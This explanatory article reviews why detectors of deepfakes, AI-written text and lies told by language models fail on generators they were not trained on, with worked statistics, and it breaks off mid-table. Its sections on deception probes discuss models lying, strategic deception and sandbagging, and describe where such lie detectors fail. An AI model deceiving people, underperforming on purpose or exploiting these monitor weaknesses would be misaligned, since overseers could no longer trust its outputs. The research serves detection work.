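# Why detectors trained on one generator fail on the next: deepfakes, AI-written text and deception probes

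## The three kinds of detector and how they are scored

A detector here is a program that scores how likely an item (a picture, an essay, an answer from a chatbot) is to be fake, machine-written or a lie. Three research fields build them. Deepfake detectors look for images, video and sound that a machine made or altered. AI-text detectors look for writing by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Deception probes look for signs that a language model's answer is a lie by examining the model's internal numbers while it answers. Almost all of these detectors learn from labelled examples, which developers can only collect from sources that already exist. In all three fields, researchers keep finding that a detector that works well on those sources does much worse on the next one.

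Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors to tell human paintings from the output of two older image models, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. On new images from the same two models, the best detector missed 0.3 percent of the AI art and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the human art. They then ran that detector, unchanged, on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model with a different architecture. The prompts came from descriptions of real paintings, which kept subjects and styles close to those of the human works. The detector missed 43 percent of these images. Its false alarm rate on human art stayed near 0.2 percent, so tracking false alarms alone would not have revealed the failure.

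An item's *generator* is whatever produced it, here an image model with its settings. Test items from the same sources as the training data are *in-distribution*, and those from other sources are *out-of-distribution*. An *unseen-generator test* uses items from a generator that contributed nothing to training or to tuning, which includes choosing the cut-off score.

### Images, video and sound

Image models make pictures differently from cameras, and the difference often leaves an *artifact*, a measurable trace of how an item was made. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, lists where detectors look for artifacts. Some check the pixels for odd texture, mismatched lighting, or a visible seam where a swapped face meets the hair. Others estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, or check for the noise pattern that a real camera sensor leaves.

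Other traces show up only in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of regular waves. Many image models compute a small grid of values and then enlarge it, which can leave a faint repeating pattern that appears as sharp peaks in the spectrum. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, report that these peaks typically correspond to patterns repeating every 4, 8 or 16 pixels and are arranged differently for each generator. They built a very simple detector that only adds up the energy at the spectrum positions matching the eight-pixel pattern. With its cut-off set to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught every Midjourney image, 54 percent of those from Stable Diffusion XL and 30 percent of those from Starry AI.

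Most detectors are neural networks that learn their own features, which are hard to identify from outside. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, most of the networks they examined still made most of their detections, so those networks must have relied largely on other features.

Video detectors can also use changes over time. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), early methods tracked blinking, head motion and local blending, but these cues cover little of a scene whose setting and camera movement are also generated. Newer detectors look for implausible changes between frames. The detector in *D3* (2025) measures how the frame-to-frame change itself changes, roughly the acceleration of the picture, which tends to be flatter in generated video than in real footage. Spectral peaks also occur in video, both within frames and along the time axis, though *Seeing What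 Matters* (2025) warns that video compression smooths away much of the fine detail that carries them. In synthetic speech, the last stage is usually a vocoder, which turns acoustic features into a waveform, and detectors check its output for an unnaturally smooth spectrum or odd phase. When a video has sound, a detector can also compare the words with the lip movements.

Deepfake detection covers two rather different tasks. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* that a face swap alters only one region of a real picture, while every pixel of a fully generated image is synthetic. A detector that looks for seams around a face therefore won't find any in a generated landscape.

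### Text

Detectors of AI-written text have only the choice of words to work with, because plain text has no pixels or sensor noise. One common design is a trained classifier. Developers collect human and machine texts and train a model, often a small language model, to output the probability that a machine wrote a given text. The classifier uses whatever features separated the two sets in training, such as word frequencies, sentence length, punctuation, stock phrases, or patterns nobody has named.

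The other design measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A detector can therefore run a passage through a scoring model and record the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

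where n is the number of tokens. If the scoring model gave each actual token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; at one tenth each, it is 10. Language models mostly write tokens that they rate as likely, so their text tends to score lower than human text, and the detector flags anything below a cut-off. Refinements compare the passage with slightly reworded copies of itself, or compare the scores of two models.

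This design needs little training, but it still depends on the generator. The scoring model must assign high probability to roughly the same text as the generator does. A higher sampling temperature also raises the perplexity of the generator's output, because it makes the generator pick unlikely tokens more often. Some human writing, such as a contract or a famous speech, is very predictable.

### How to build a deception probe

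A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input. Researchers hope that if a model internally represents what it is writing as false, some direction in the space of activations tracks this, so a probe could detect a lie that isn't apparent from the text.

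Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, follow a fairly standard recipe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta:

1. Collect honest and deceptive responses. Theirs came from role-play scenarios, which GPT-4o had labelled honest, deceptive or ambiguous. They dropped the ambiguous ones.
2. Run each prompt and response through the model and record the activations at one layer. They used layer 15, which had transferred best between datasets in earlier work.
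3. Average the activations over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. Each response is now a single list of numbers, h.
4. Rescale the numbers so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training set, then fit a logistic regression. This gives a weight for every number (the list w) and a constant b, chosen so that the labelled lies score near 1 and the honest responses near 0.
5. Set a threshold, the score above which the probe raises a flag.

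The fitted probe computes P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b). Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a version with no fitting, in which w is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

The art detector is built in almost the same way as a deception probe. Thakur and colleagues took CLIP, a network already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, left it unchanged, and fitted one linear layer to the 768 numbers it computes for each picture. The difference is that CLIP processes pictures it did not make, whereas a deception probe normally reads the model whose honesty is in doubt.

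Researchers can make different choices at every step of building a probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes. Some used activations from many tokens of a response, and others used a single token, such as the last one in the answer. The probes differed most in their training data. One learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, and another from the same scientific facts placed after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest. The training sets ranged from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers yes and no, to almost 130,000 responses.

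Training data matters this much because a linear fit will use anything that separates the classes. A *shortcut* is a feature that separates them in the training data but is not the property of interest. If every lie in the set follows an instruction to lie, the instruction is a shortcut, and a probe can score perfectly by detecting only the instruction. The usual precaution is *paired data*, in which positive and negative examples are matched in content, format and processing so that only the property of interest differs.

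### Other ways to catch a lie

Some lie detectors don't use activations, and the simplest method is to ask the model. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) asked models "Did you lie?" after a conversation and had them answer A for yes or B for no. It tested this with prompting alone and also after fine-tuning, which means further training of the model itself, on about 5,000 labelled examples at a time. Fine-tuning a detector can change the model's own processing, whereas a probe only reads it.

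Another approach uses a second language model as a judge. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, the judge reads the conversation, including any written-out reasoning but not the opening instructions. It then rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag. Such a judge can work on a model whose internals are inaccessible, but it has only the transcript as evidence.

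Some detectors are hybrids. Cooney and colleagues train a probe on the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". They also test a classifier based on how strongly the model leans towards yes on each of 50 unrelated yes/no follow-up questions.

### What counts as a generator

Ren and colleagues count 291 image generators in their test collection. The version of an image model also matters, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 behaved like different sources in the art case. For text, the generator is the language model together with its sampling settings and prompt. For lies, it is the model together with whatever made it lie: an instruction, a role, pressure from a user, or fine-tuning. Moving a probe from role-played lies to *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, therefore changes the generator even if the model stays the same.

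A response is *on-policy* if the studied model wrote it, and *off-policy* if someone or something else wrote it and the researchers fed it to the model. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it.

Labels for lies are shakier than labels for where an image came from. An image's origin is a fact about its history, and someone who knows that history knows what happened even in awkward cases, such as the real photographs that Mandelli and colleagues passed through part of an image generator, which look nearly unchanged but pick up synthetic traces. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and definitions vary. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and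 Nanda, 2025) addresses the narrower category of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Suppose a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, but under a definition that requires an intent to mislead, it may be acting.

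A trace left by Stable Diffusion 2.1 is evidence that a picture is synthetic, though other generators may not leave the same trace. A trace of role-play, however, is not evidence of lying, because characters can also tell the truth.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a detector gives these scores, where higher means more likely fake:

| Items | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five fakes from a known generator | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
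| Five genuine items | 0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Five fakes from a new generator | 0.60, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.35 |

The fakes are the positives and the genuine items are the negatives. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four of the five fakes from the known generator, a *true positive rate* of 80 percent. It flags none of the genuine items, so the *false positive rate* is 0. Lowering the threshold can catch more fakes, but it can also flag more genuine items. At 0.35, the detector would catch the fifth fake but also flag the genuine item that scored 0.42, raising the false positive rate to 20 percent.

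*AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Five fakes and five genuine items make 25 pairs, and the fake scores higher in all but one, where the fake scores 0.40 and the genuine item 0.42. The AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means genuine items tend to score above fakes.

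Fakes from the new generator also score higher than the real items in 24 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.96. But at the threshold of 0.5, the detector catches only one of the five fakes. A threshold of 0.43 would catch four with no false alarms, but the old data gave no reason to choose it, because every threshold from 0.43 to 0.70 gives identical results on the known generator. Finding the right threshold takes labelled examples from the new source, which the operator lacks. The art detector failed largely in this way. Its AUROC fell only from 0.9999 to 0.966, while its misses rose from 0.3 to 43 percent.

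Many studies instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged. It does depend on the threshold, and in the example it drops from 0.9 to 0.6. None of these figures is enough to predict how many flags will be correct in daily use, because that also depends on how common fakes are.

The threshold is easy to set incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that a probe flags 1 percent of a model's answers to everyday instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their well-known probe had a true positive rate of at least 96 percent at 1 percent false positives. When Cooney and colleagues re-ran that probe, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected the code, the true positive rate was 73.2 percent.

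A single score also does not show which sources a detector can handle. Researchers can train one detector per source, test each on every source, and arrange the scores in a *transfer matrix*, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores, and the other cells hold each detector's scores on sources it was not trained on.

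## Theory: why learning one generator can mislead about the next

A developer who trains a detector on fakes from one generator, A, is solving a statistical problem with a known best answer. For any item x, let P(x | A) be the probability that A produces x, and P(x | genuine) the probability of x among genuine items. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio:

L(x) = P(x | A) / P(x | genuine)

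To see why, suppose the detector may flag at most 1 percent of genuine items. Flagging x uses up P(x | genuine) of that allowance and catches P(x | A) of A's fakes. The detector therefore catches the most fakes if it flags the items with the highest ratio L = P(x | A) / P(x | genuine) first and stops when the allowance runs out. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that no detector of AI text can beat this rule. An ordinary classifier approximates it. With equal numbers of fake and genuine items, plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the classifier learns to output the probability L/(1 + L), which ranks items in the same order as L.

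This formula does not include the output of a second generator, B, so the best detector for A is the same whatever B produces. That detector may also work on B if the two generators leave similar traces, but a perfect score on A does not show whether they do. Adding B's fakes to the training set changes the formula, but it still leaves out any third generator, C.

### A worked example with two features

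Suppose a detector measures two features of each image. Among genuine images, the features vary independently, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Fakes from generator A have the same spread, but their averages are 4 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The shift in feature 1 might come from a sharp spectral peak, and the shift in feature 2 from slightly excessive smoothness.

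1. *Weights.* For bell curves of equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out as 4x₁ + x₂ − 8.5, where x₁ and x₂ are the two features. The fitted weights are therefore proportional to (4, 1).
2. *Scores.* Take the score 4x₁ + x₂. Genuine images average 0, with variance 4² + 1² = 17 and so a standard deviation of 4.12. A's fakes average 4×4 + 1×1 = 17, which is d = 17/4.12 = 4.12 standard deviations higher.
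3. *AUROC.* The gap between a random fake's score and a random genuine one averages d standard deviations and itself has a standard deviation of √2 of them. The AUROC is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For A this is Φ(2.92) = 0.998.
4. *Threshold.* One percent of genuine images score more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, so the threshold is 9.59. The detector catches Φ(4.12 − 2.33) of A's fakes, or 96 percent.

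Now run the same detector, unchanged, on two other generators. B shifts the features by (0, 1) and C by (−2, 1).

| Generator | Shift | Average score | d | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 17 | 4.12 | 0.998 | 96% |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.568 | 2% |
| C | (−2, 1) | −7 | −1.70 | 0.115 | under 0.01% |

All three generators shift feature 2 by the same amount, so a detector that used only feature 2 would have an AUROC of 0.76 on each.

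The numbers are invented, but the formulas describe real probes quite well. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) used them to study linear probes on Llama and Qwen language models in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Within each class, the probe scores mostly followed a bell curve. The AUROC on unseen datasets was close to Φ(d/√2), with no constants to adjust.

### Four causes of failure

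The detector gives some weight to feature 2, which A and B share, but four times as much to feature 1. On B, feature 1 is pure noise, which outweighs the small signal from feature 2. Tests on A barely reveal the problem, because dropping feature 2 altogether would lower the AUROC there only from 0.9982 to 0.9977.

Yoo and Skapars found a similar pattern in their role-play probe, which had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained directly on sandbagging reached 0.869, so the activations did contain the information. Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation and used labelled sandbagging examples to choose which to keep, while still fitting the weights to role-play data alone. With about 14 directions, the probe reached 0.832, so the role-play data already contained a usable shared trace. Keeping the directions that the original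 probe weighted most heavily didn't help, because those were the ones that failed to transfer. The experiment covers only one small model and one training set, but it is close to a direct demonstration of crowding out.

A second problem is that the detector labels anything without A's trace "genuine". Its score measures resemblance to A, and it has learned nothing about what genuine images have in common. An image with both features at −10 would be unlike anything in the training data, but its score of −50 would rate it as extremely genuine. With the threshold halfway between the classes, at 8.5, the detector correctly classifies 98 percent of genuine images but catches only 3 percent of B's fakes.

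*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) reported almost the same figures for a real detector. Earlier researchers had trained it on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. It caught about 60 percent of the fakes from two other GANs. In tests on two diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and on OpenAI's DALL-E, it recognized over 99 percent of the real images but caught only 3 to 5 percent of the fakes. Its average accuracy in those tests was near 50 percent, about the same as random guessing, but random guessing would also have flagged half the real photographs.

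When Ojha and colleagues plotted the network's internal features, ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while real photographs and diffusion images were mixed together in another. The GAN images also had a repeating pattern in their spectrum that the diffusion images lacked. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the network learned only to check for this pattern, which was enough to reduce its training error.

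Newer detectors have the same bias. *SciFigDetect* (2026), which tests detectors on AI-made scientific figures, reports that existing detectors lean heavily towards "real". A detector trained on figures from the generator Nano Banana scored 97.57 percent on that source and 28.40 percent on figures from a GPT model. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which combined three image detectors, also reports this failure recurring.

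C lowers feature 1 where A raised it, so the more typical a fake is of C, the more genuine it looks to the detector. Reversing the score would make the detector work on C but fail on A. Real probes can fail this way too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on data in which a model was told to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28.

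Two generators may also share no trace. Suppose generator D leaves features 1 and 2 alone and shifts a third feature by 3. That feature alone would detect D with an AUROC of 0.98. But A's fakes don't differ from genuine images on it, so a detector trained on A gives it zero weight and performs at chance on D. Reweighting the first two features would not help, and A's data contain no evidence that the third one matters.

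Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception is like this. A single universal probe raised their average AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance. Specialised probes can outperform a universal one even when the types share a weaker common trace. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that one probe trained jointly on all their kinds of falsehood did well on every kind, including those where probes trained on a single kind had failed. Poor transfer between two sources is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

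### Shortcuts

A shortcut, unlike feature 1 in the example, is not even real evidence that A made the image. For instance, if the genuine photographs are JPEG-compressed and the fakes are not, compression separates the classes perfectly.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works in-distribution but fails out-of-distribution. Their example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by the object's shape, its number of white pixels (moons had fewer), or its position. All three rules work equally well on new pictures made the same way, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network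 learned. Shuffling the positions reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended answer. The usual training objective also puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once a simple rule has brought the error down. What counts as a simple rule depends partly on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position in this way. More data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, because the new examples tend to contain it too.

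Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, list compression, resolution, subject matter and differences in the frequency spectrum as known shortcuts in image detection. They also found that a detector's training error fell steeply within about 100 steps, and took this as a sign that it learns shortcuts first. That is plausible, but the error would fall the same way if the detector were learning an obvious and legitimate artifact.

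Unlike a missing artifact, this kind of shortcut can also cause false alarms. Suppose feature 1 measures compression, and genuine photographs from a new website have a value of 4, which is typical of A's fakes. Their average score is 16, above the threshold of 9.59, so the detector would flag 94 percent of them.

### Equally accurate detectors that disagree

In the example, (4, 1) is the only best set of weights for A, up to scale, so any developer with enough data would end up with the same detector and the same failure. Often there is no single best solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

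Suppose the example had an extra feature that exactly copied feature 1 in all the training data. One detector might put its weight of 4 on the original and another might put it on the copy. They would give every image from A the same score, so no test on A could predict which would still work on a new generator. If that generator shifts the original by 4 but leaves the copy as independent noise, the first detector's AUROC is still 0.998, while the second's falls to 0.568.

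D'Amour and colleagues found a real case much like this in genetics, where neighbouring variants in the genome are often near-duplicates. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different set of variants, with one from each group of near-duplicates. The predictors performed similarly on British patients, but their scores varied far more on non-British patients. A predictor's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

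They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Most of the drop was common to all 50 copies, so underspecification explains the spread between them but not the drop.

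### When does good performance carry over?

The best-known theorem on transfer gives a condition under which a detector must work on a new source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

ε(h, T) ≤ ε(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a detector from some class, such as all linear detectors. S is the source data it was trained on, such as genuine images mixed with generator A's fakes, and T is the target data, such as genuine images mixed with generator B's fakes. ε(h, S) and ε(h, T) are the fractions of items in S and T that h misclassifies.

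The divergence d(S, T) measures how much S and T differ in ways that detectors in this class can pick up. For any two detectors in the class, there is a gap between how often they disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The divergence is twice the largest such gap. Developers can estimate it without labels, essentially by training a classifier to distinguish S items from T items. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single detector in the class can achieve. A full version of the theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

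If all three terms on the right are small, the detector is sure to work on the target. If λ is large, no single detector in the class does well on both the source and the target. Estimating λ requires labelled items from the target, as does finding the right threshold.

Large terms don't prove that a detector will fail, though, because their sum is only an upper limit on its error. Take the detector trained on A, with its threshold at 8.5 and equal numbers of fake and genuine images. Its error on A is 0.02, half the divergence between A and B is 0.48, and λ is about 0.45 for linear detectors. These add up to a limit of about 0.95 on B, where the true error is 0.49 and guessing would give 0.5.

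Many methods try to improve transfer by making the sources look alike to the detector, which shrinks the divergence. Using only feature 2 reduces the divergence to zero, since A and B shift that feature equally. But the error on A rises to 0.31 and λ to 0.62, so the guarantee hardly improves, to 0.93, although the true error on B falls to 0.31. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower limit on the joint error for any method that makes sources look alike, so this kind of increase in error can occur beyond this example.

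### When are fakes too similar to detect?

Other theorems limit what any detector could achieve, however its developers trained it. They depend on the total variation distance, TV, between two distributions such as human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At any threshold, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a matching limit for AUROC:

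AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 or a balanced accuracy above 60 percent. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90 percent of machine text while flagging only 1 percent of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

These are upper limits, and even the best detector may not reach them. In the two-feature example, B has a TV of 0.38 from genuine images, which caps the AUROC at 0.81. The best detector for B, which uses only feature 2, gets 0.76, while the detector trained on A gets 0.57. The gap between 0.76 and 1 comes from B's similarity to genuine images, and the drop from 0.76 to 0.57 comes from using the wrong feature. C's fakes are fairly easy to catch, since C has a TV of 0.74 and the best detector for it reaches 0.94, but the detector trained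 on A usually scores them as less likely to be fake than genuine images.

More evidence also affects the two failures differently. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples from the same source grows, so detection remains possible as long as machine and human text differ at all. With 16 images from B, averaging feature 2 gives an AUROC of 0.998, while the detector trained on A reaches 0.75. On C, averaging makes that detector more reliably wrong, and its AUROC falls almost to 0. This result requires independent samples known to share a source, which a teacher with a single essay does not have.

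Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better language models imitate human text more closely, which lowers TV. They present this as an assumption with some experimental support, since the theorem doesn't establish it. In an artificial language where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. The larger models were closer to the web text. Grouping tokens can hide differences but not create them, so these figures only set a minimum for the true TV. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, whereas chatbots are trained further to give helpful answers, which may move their style away from ordinary human writing.

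### Predictions that experiments can check

Training a detector on each of the three generators in turn gives a full transfer matrix of AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.568 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| C | 0.013 | 0.624 | 0.943 |

The detector trained on B works better on A than the detector trained on A works on B, because B's fakes have only the weak shared trace to learn from. Real matrices should often be lopsided in the same way. The detector trained on B also has the lowest in-distribution score of the three, but it is the most dependable across all three generators. So choosing the detector with the best in-distribution score can mean choosing one that transfers badly.

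*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports a mild version of this trade-off for probes moved from one language model to another. Simple probes based on the difference between class averages beat fitted logistic probes on three datasets, narrowly beat them on a fourth and tied on a fifth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one change of settings lowered the AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the new model from 0.81 to 0.82.

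If crowding out is the cause, weakening the strong trace before training should improve transfer. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening* (2026), using nine diffusion generators and training on one at a time. They reduced each image to its fine noise and filtered out the correlations between nearby pixels, which tend to differ from one generator to the next. Average accuracy on unseen generators rose by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 without the filtering. Two generators, Adobe Firefly and Glide, remained distinct from the others after filtering, and results involving them stayed poor.

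Other measurements can distinguish the remaining explanations. An AUROC near 0.5 on a new source is consistent with a missing or obscured trace, while one far below 0.5 suggests that a feature now indicates the opposite class. If a new detector trained on the new source does well, that source's fakes differ enough from genuine items to be detected. A rise in misses with steady false alarms is consistent with a missing artifact, as with the art detector on Stable Diffusion 3.5. A jump in false alarms when the genuine items come from a new place suggests that the detector learned a shortcut. If detectors retrained with different random seeds agree on the old source but vary widely on the new one, the training data did not determine which features they use.

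## Image, video and audio detectors tested on unseen generators

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2020), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on real photographs and fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, then tested it on ten other generators. They reported that for most of the ten, it was good at ranking fakes as more likely to be fake than real images. The classifier usually transferred better when they randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed the training images, perhaps because this weakened traces that only ProGAN leaves.

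The ten unseen generators were also convolutional networks, and several were GANs like ProGAN, so they may have left similar traces in their images. Wang's team measured average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on how a detector ranks items. In later tests by Ojha and colleagues, the same detector missed almost every diffusion image at a fixed threshold.

### Image detectors straight from the download page

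Ren and colleagues tested detectors as most people use them, without retraining. They downloaded 23 pretrained detectors, which cover 16 methods, and ran them at a threshold of 0.5 on samples from 12 datasets covering 291 generators. Four of the ten authors list addresses at scam.ai, a deepfake detection company that stands to gain if free detectors look weak.

The best detector, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0 percent accuracy, though one of the paper's tables lists 78.0. The worst, CNNSpot, the 2020 detector from Wang's team, averaged 37.5 percent. It scored 65 percent on its best dataset and 5 percent on SynthBuster, a set of images from commercial tools.

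Whether an accuracy of 37.5 percent is worse than guessing depends on how many of the test images are fake. Ren and colleagues describe their test samples as balanced. If that means equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that flags nothing scores 50 percent, and one that scores near zero gets almost every image of both kinds wrong. Yet one detector scored 0.2 percent on one dataset, and another detector scored 99.8 percent on one dataset and 3.2 percent on a different one. Such scores make more sense if some of the datasets contain only fakes. For those datasets, accuracy is the share of fakes caught, and a detector that flagged every image would score 100 percent. The averages across datasets probably mix the two kinds of score, so 50 percent is not a reliable baseline for guessing.

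On average, the detectors caught 87 percent of fakes from ProGAN and 73 percent from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 18 to 30 percent from the newer Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7. The average fell from about 79 percent for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38 percent for those released in 2024. A few detectors still caught nearly all fakes from many recent models, while others missed almost all of them. The overall decline doesn't prove that newer images contain fewer traces of generation, because the detectors' training data included more of the older generators.

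Overlap between training and test data makes some datasets look easier than they would be in a strict test on unseen generators. For example, the detectors averaged 80 percent on GenImage, a well-known collection that some of them had trained on.

A detector's rank on one dataset often predicted its rank on another poorly. Ren and colleagues computed the correlation between detector rankings for each pair of datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. The winner of a single published comparison may therefore be mediocre on a user's own images.

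Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matter more than a detector's architecture. Results from three versions of the AIDE detector, which share a design but were trained on different fakes, support this. All three scored above 98 percent on GenImage. On MNW, a collection from 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage's varied fakes scored 53.5 percent and the one trained on ProGAN scored 4.7 percent.

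The DRCT detectors showed the opposite pattern. On one set of diffusion images, switching their training fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 changed the score by at most 3.4 percentage points, while switching the underlying network changed it by at least 27. But the two versions of Stable Diffusion are closely related, so this comparison hardly varied the training data. It is safer to conclude that either the training data or the network can make a large difference.

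### Video: from swapped faces to generated scenes

Many video detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset in which software swapped or reanimated faces in real footage. Newer tests such as TalkingHeadBench (2026) cover animated faces driven by speech. The latest video models generate the whole scene.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on clips of one person speaking in public. They collected 271 real clips and used an AI model to describe each one. Seven video models, including Google's Veo 3.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine, generated clips from these descriptions. Three of the models also generated clips from the first frames of real clips, bringing the total to 2,420 synthetic clips. All clips are five seconds long and have the same resolution, with no sound or captions.

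The nine detectors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on CelebDF++, another collection of altered faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on DF26. The best was GenD-PE, which was designed to transfer better and shares two authors with DF26.

A detector with an overall AUROC near 0.5 can still perform much better or worse than chance on single generators. DFD-FCG reached 0.765 on clips that HunyuanVideo made from text and 0.205 on clips from Grok Imagine, so good and reversed detection partly cancelled out in its overall AUROC of 0.498. Eight of the nine detectors were below 0.5 on Grok Imagine, and one was at 0.136. They usually scored its clips as more genuine than real recordings, as the detector trained on generator A did with generator C in the worked example.

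Shykula and colleagues then checked how much of the failure came from old training data. They retrained GenD-PE on one new generator at a time, using only clips of official statements, and tested it on casual videos and studio interviews. The AUROCs form part of a transfer matrix:

| Trained on | Grok Imagine | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | HunyuanVideo, from image | Wan 2.2, from image | LTX 2.3, from image |
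|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.691 | 0.865 |
| HunyuanVideo, from image | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Wan 2.2, from image | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
| LTX 2.3, from image | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.506 | 0.604 | 0.785 |

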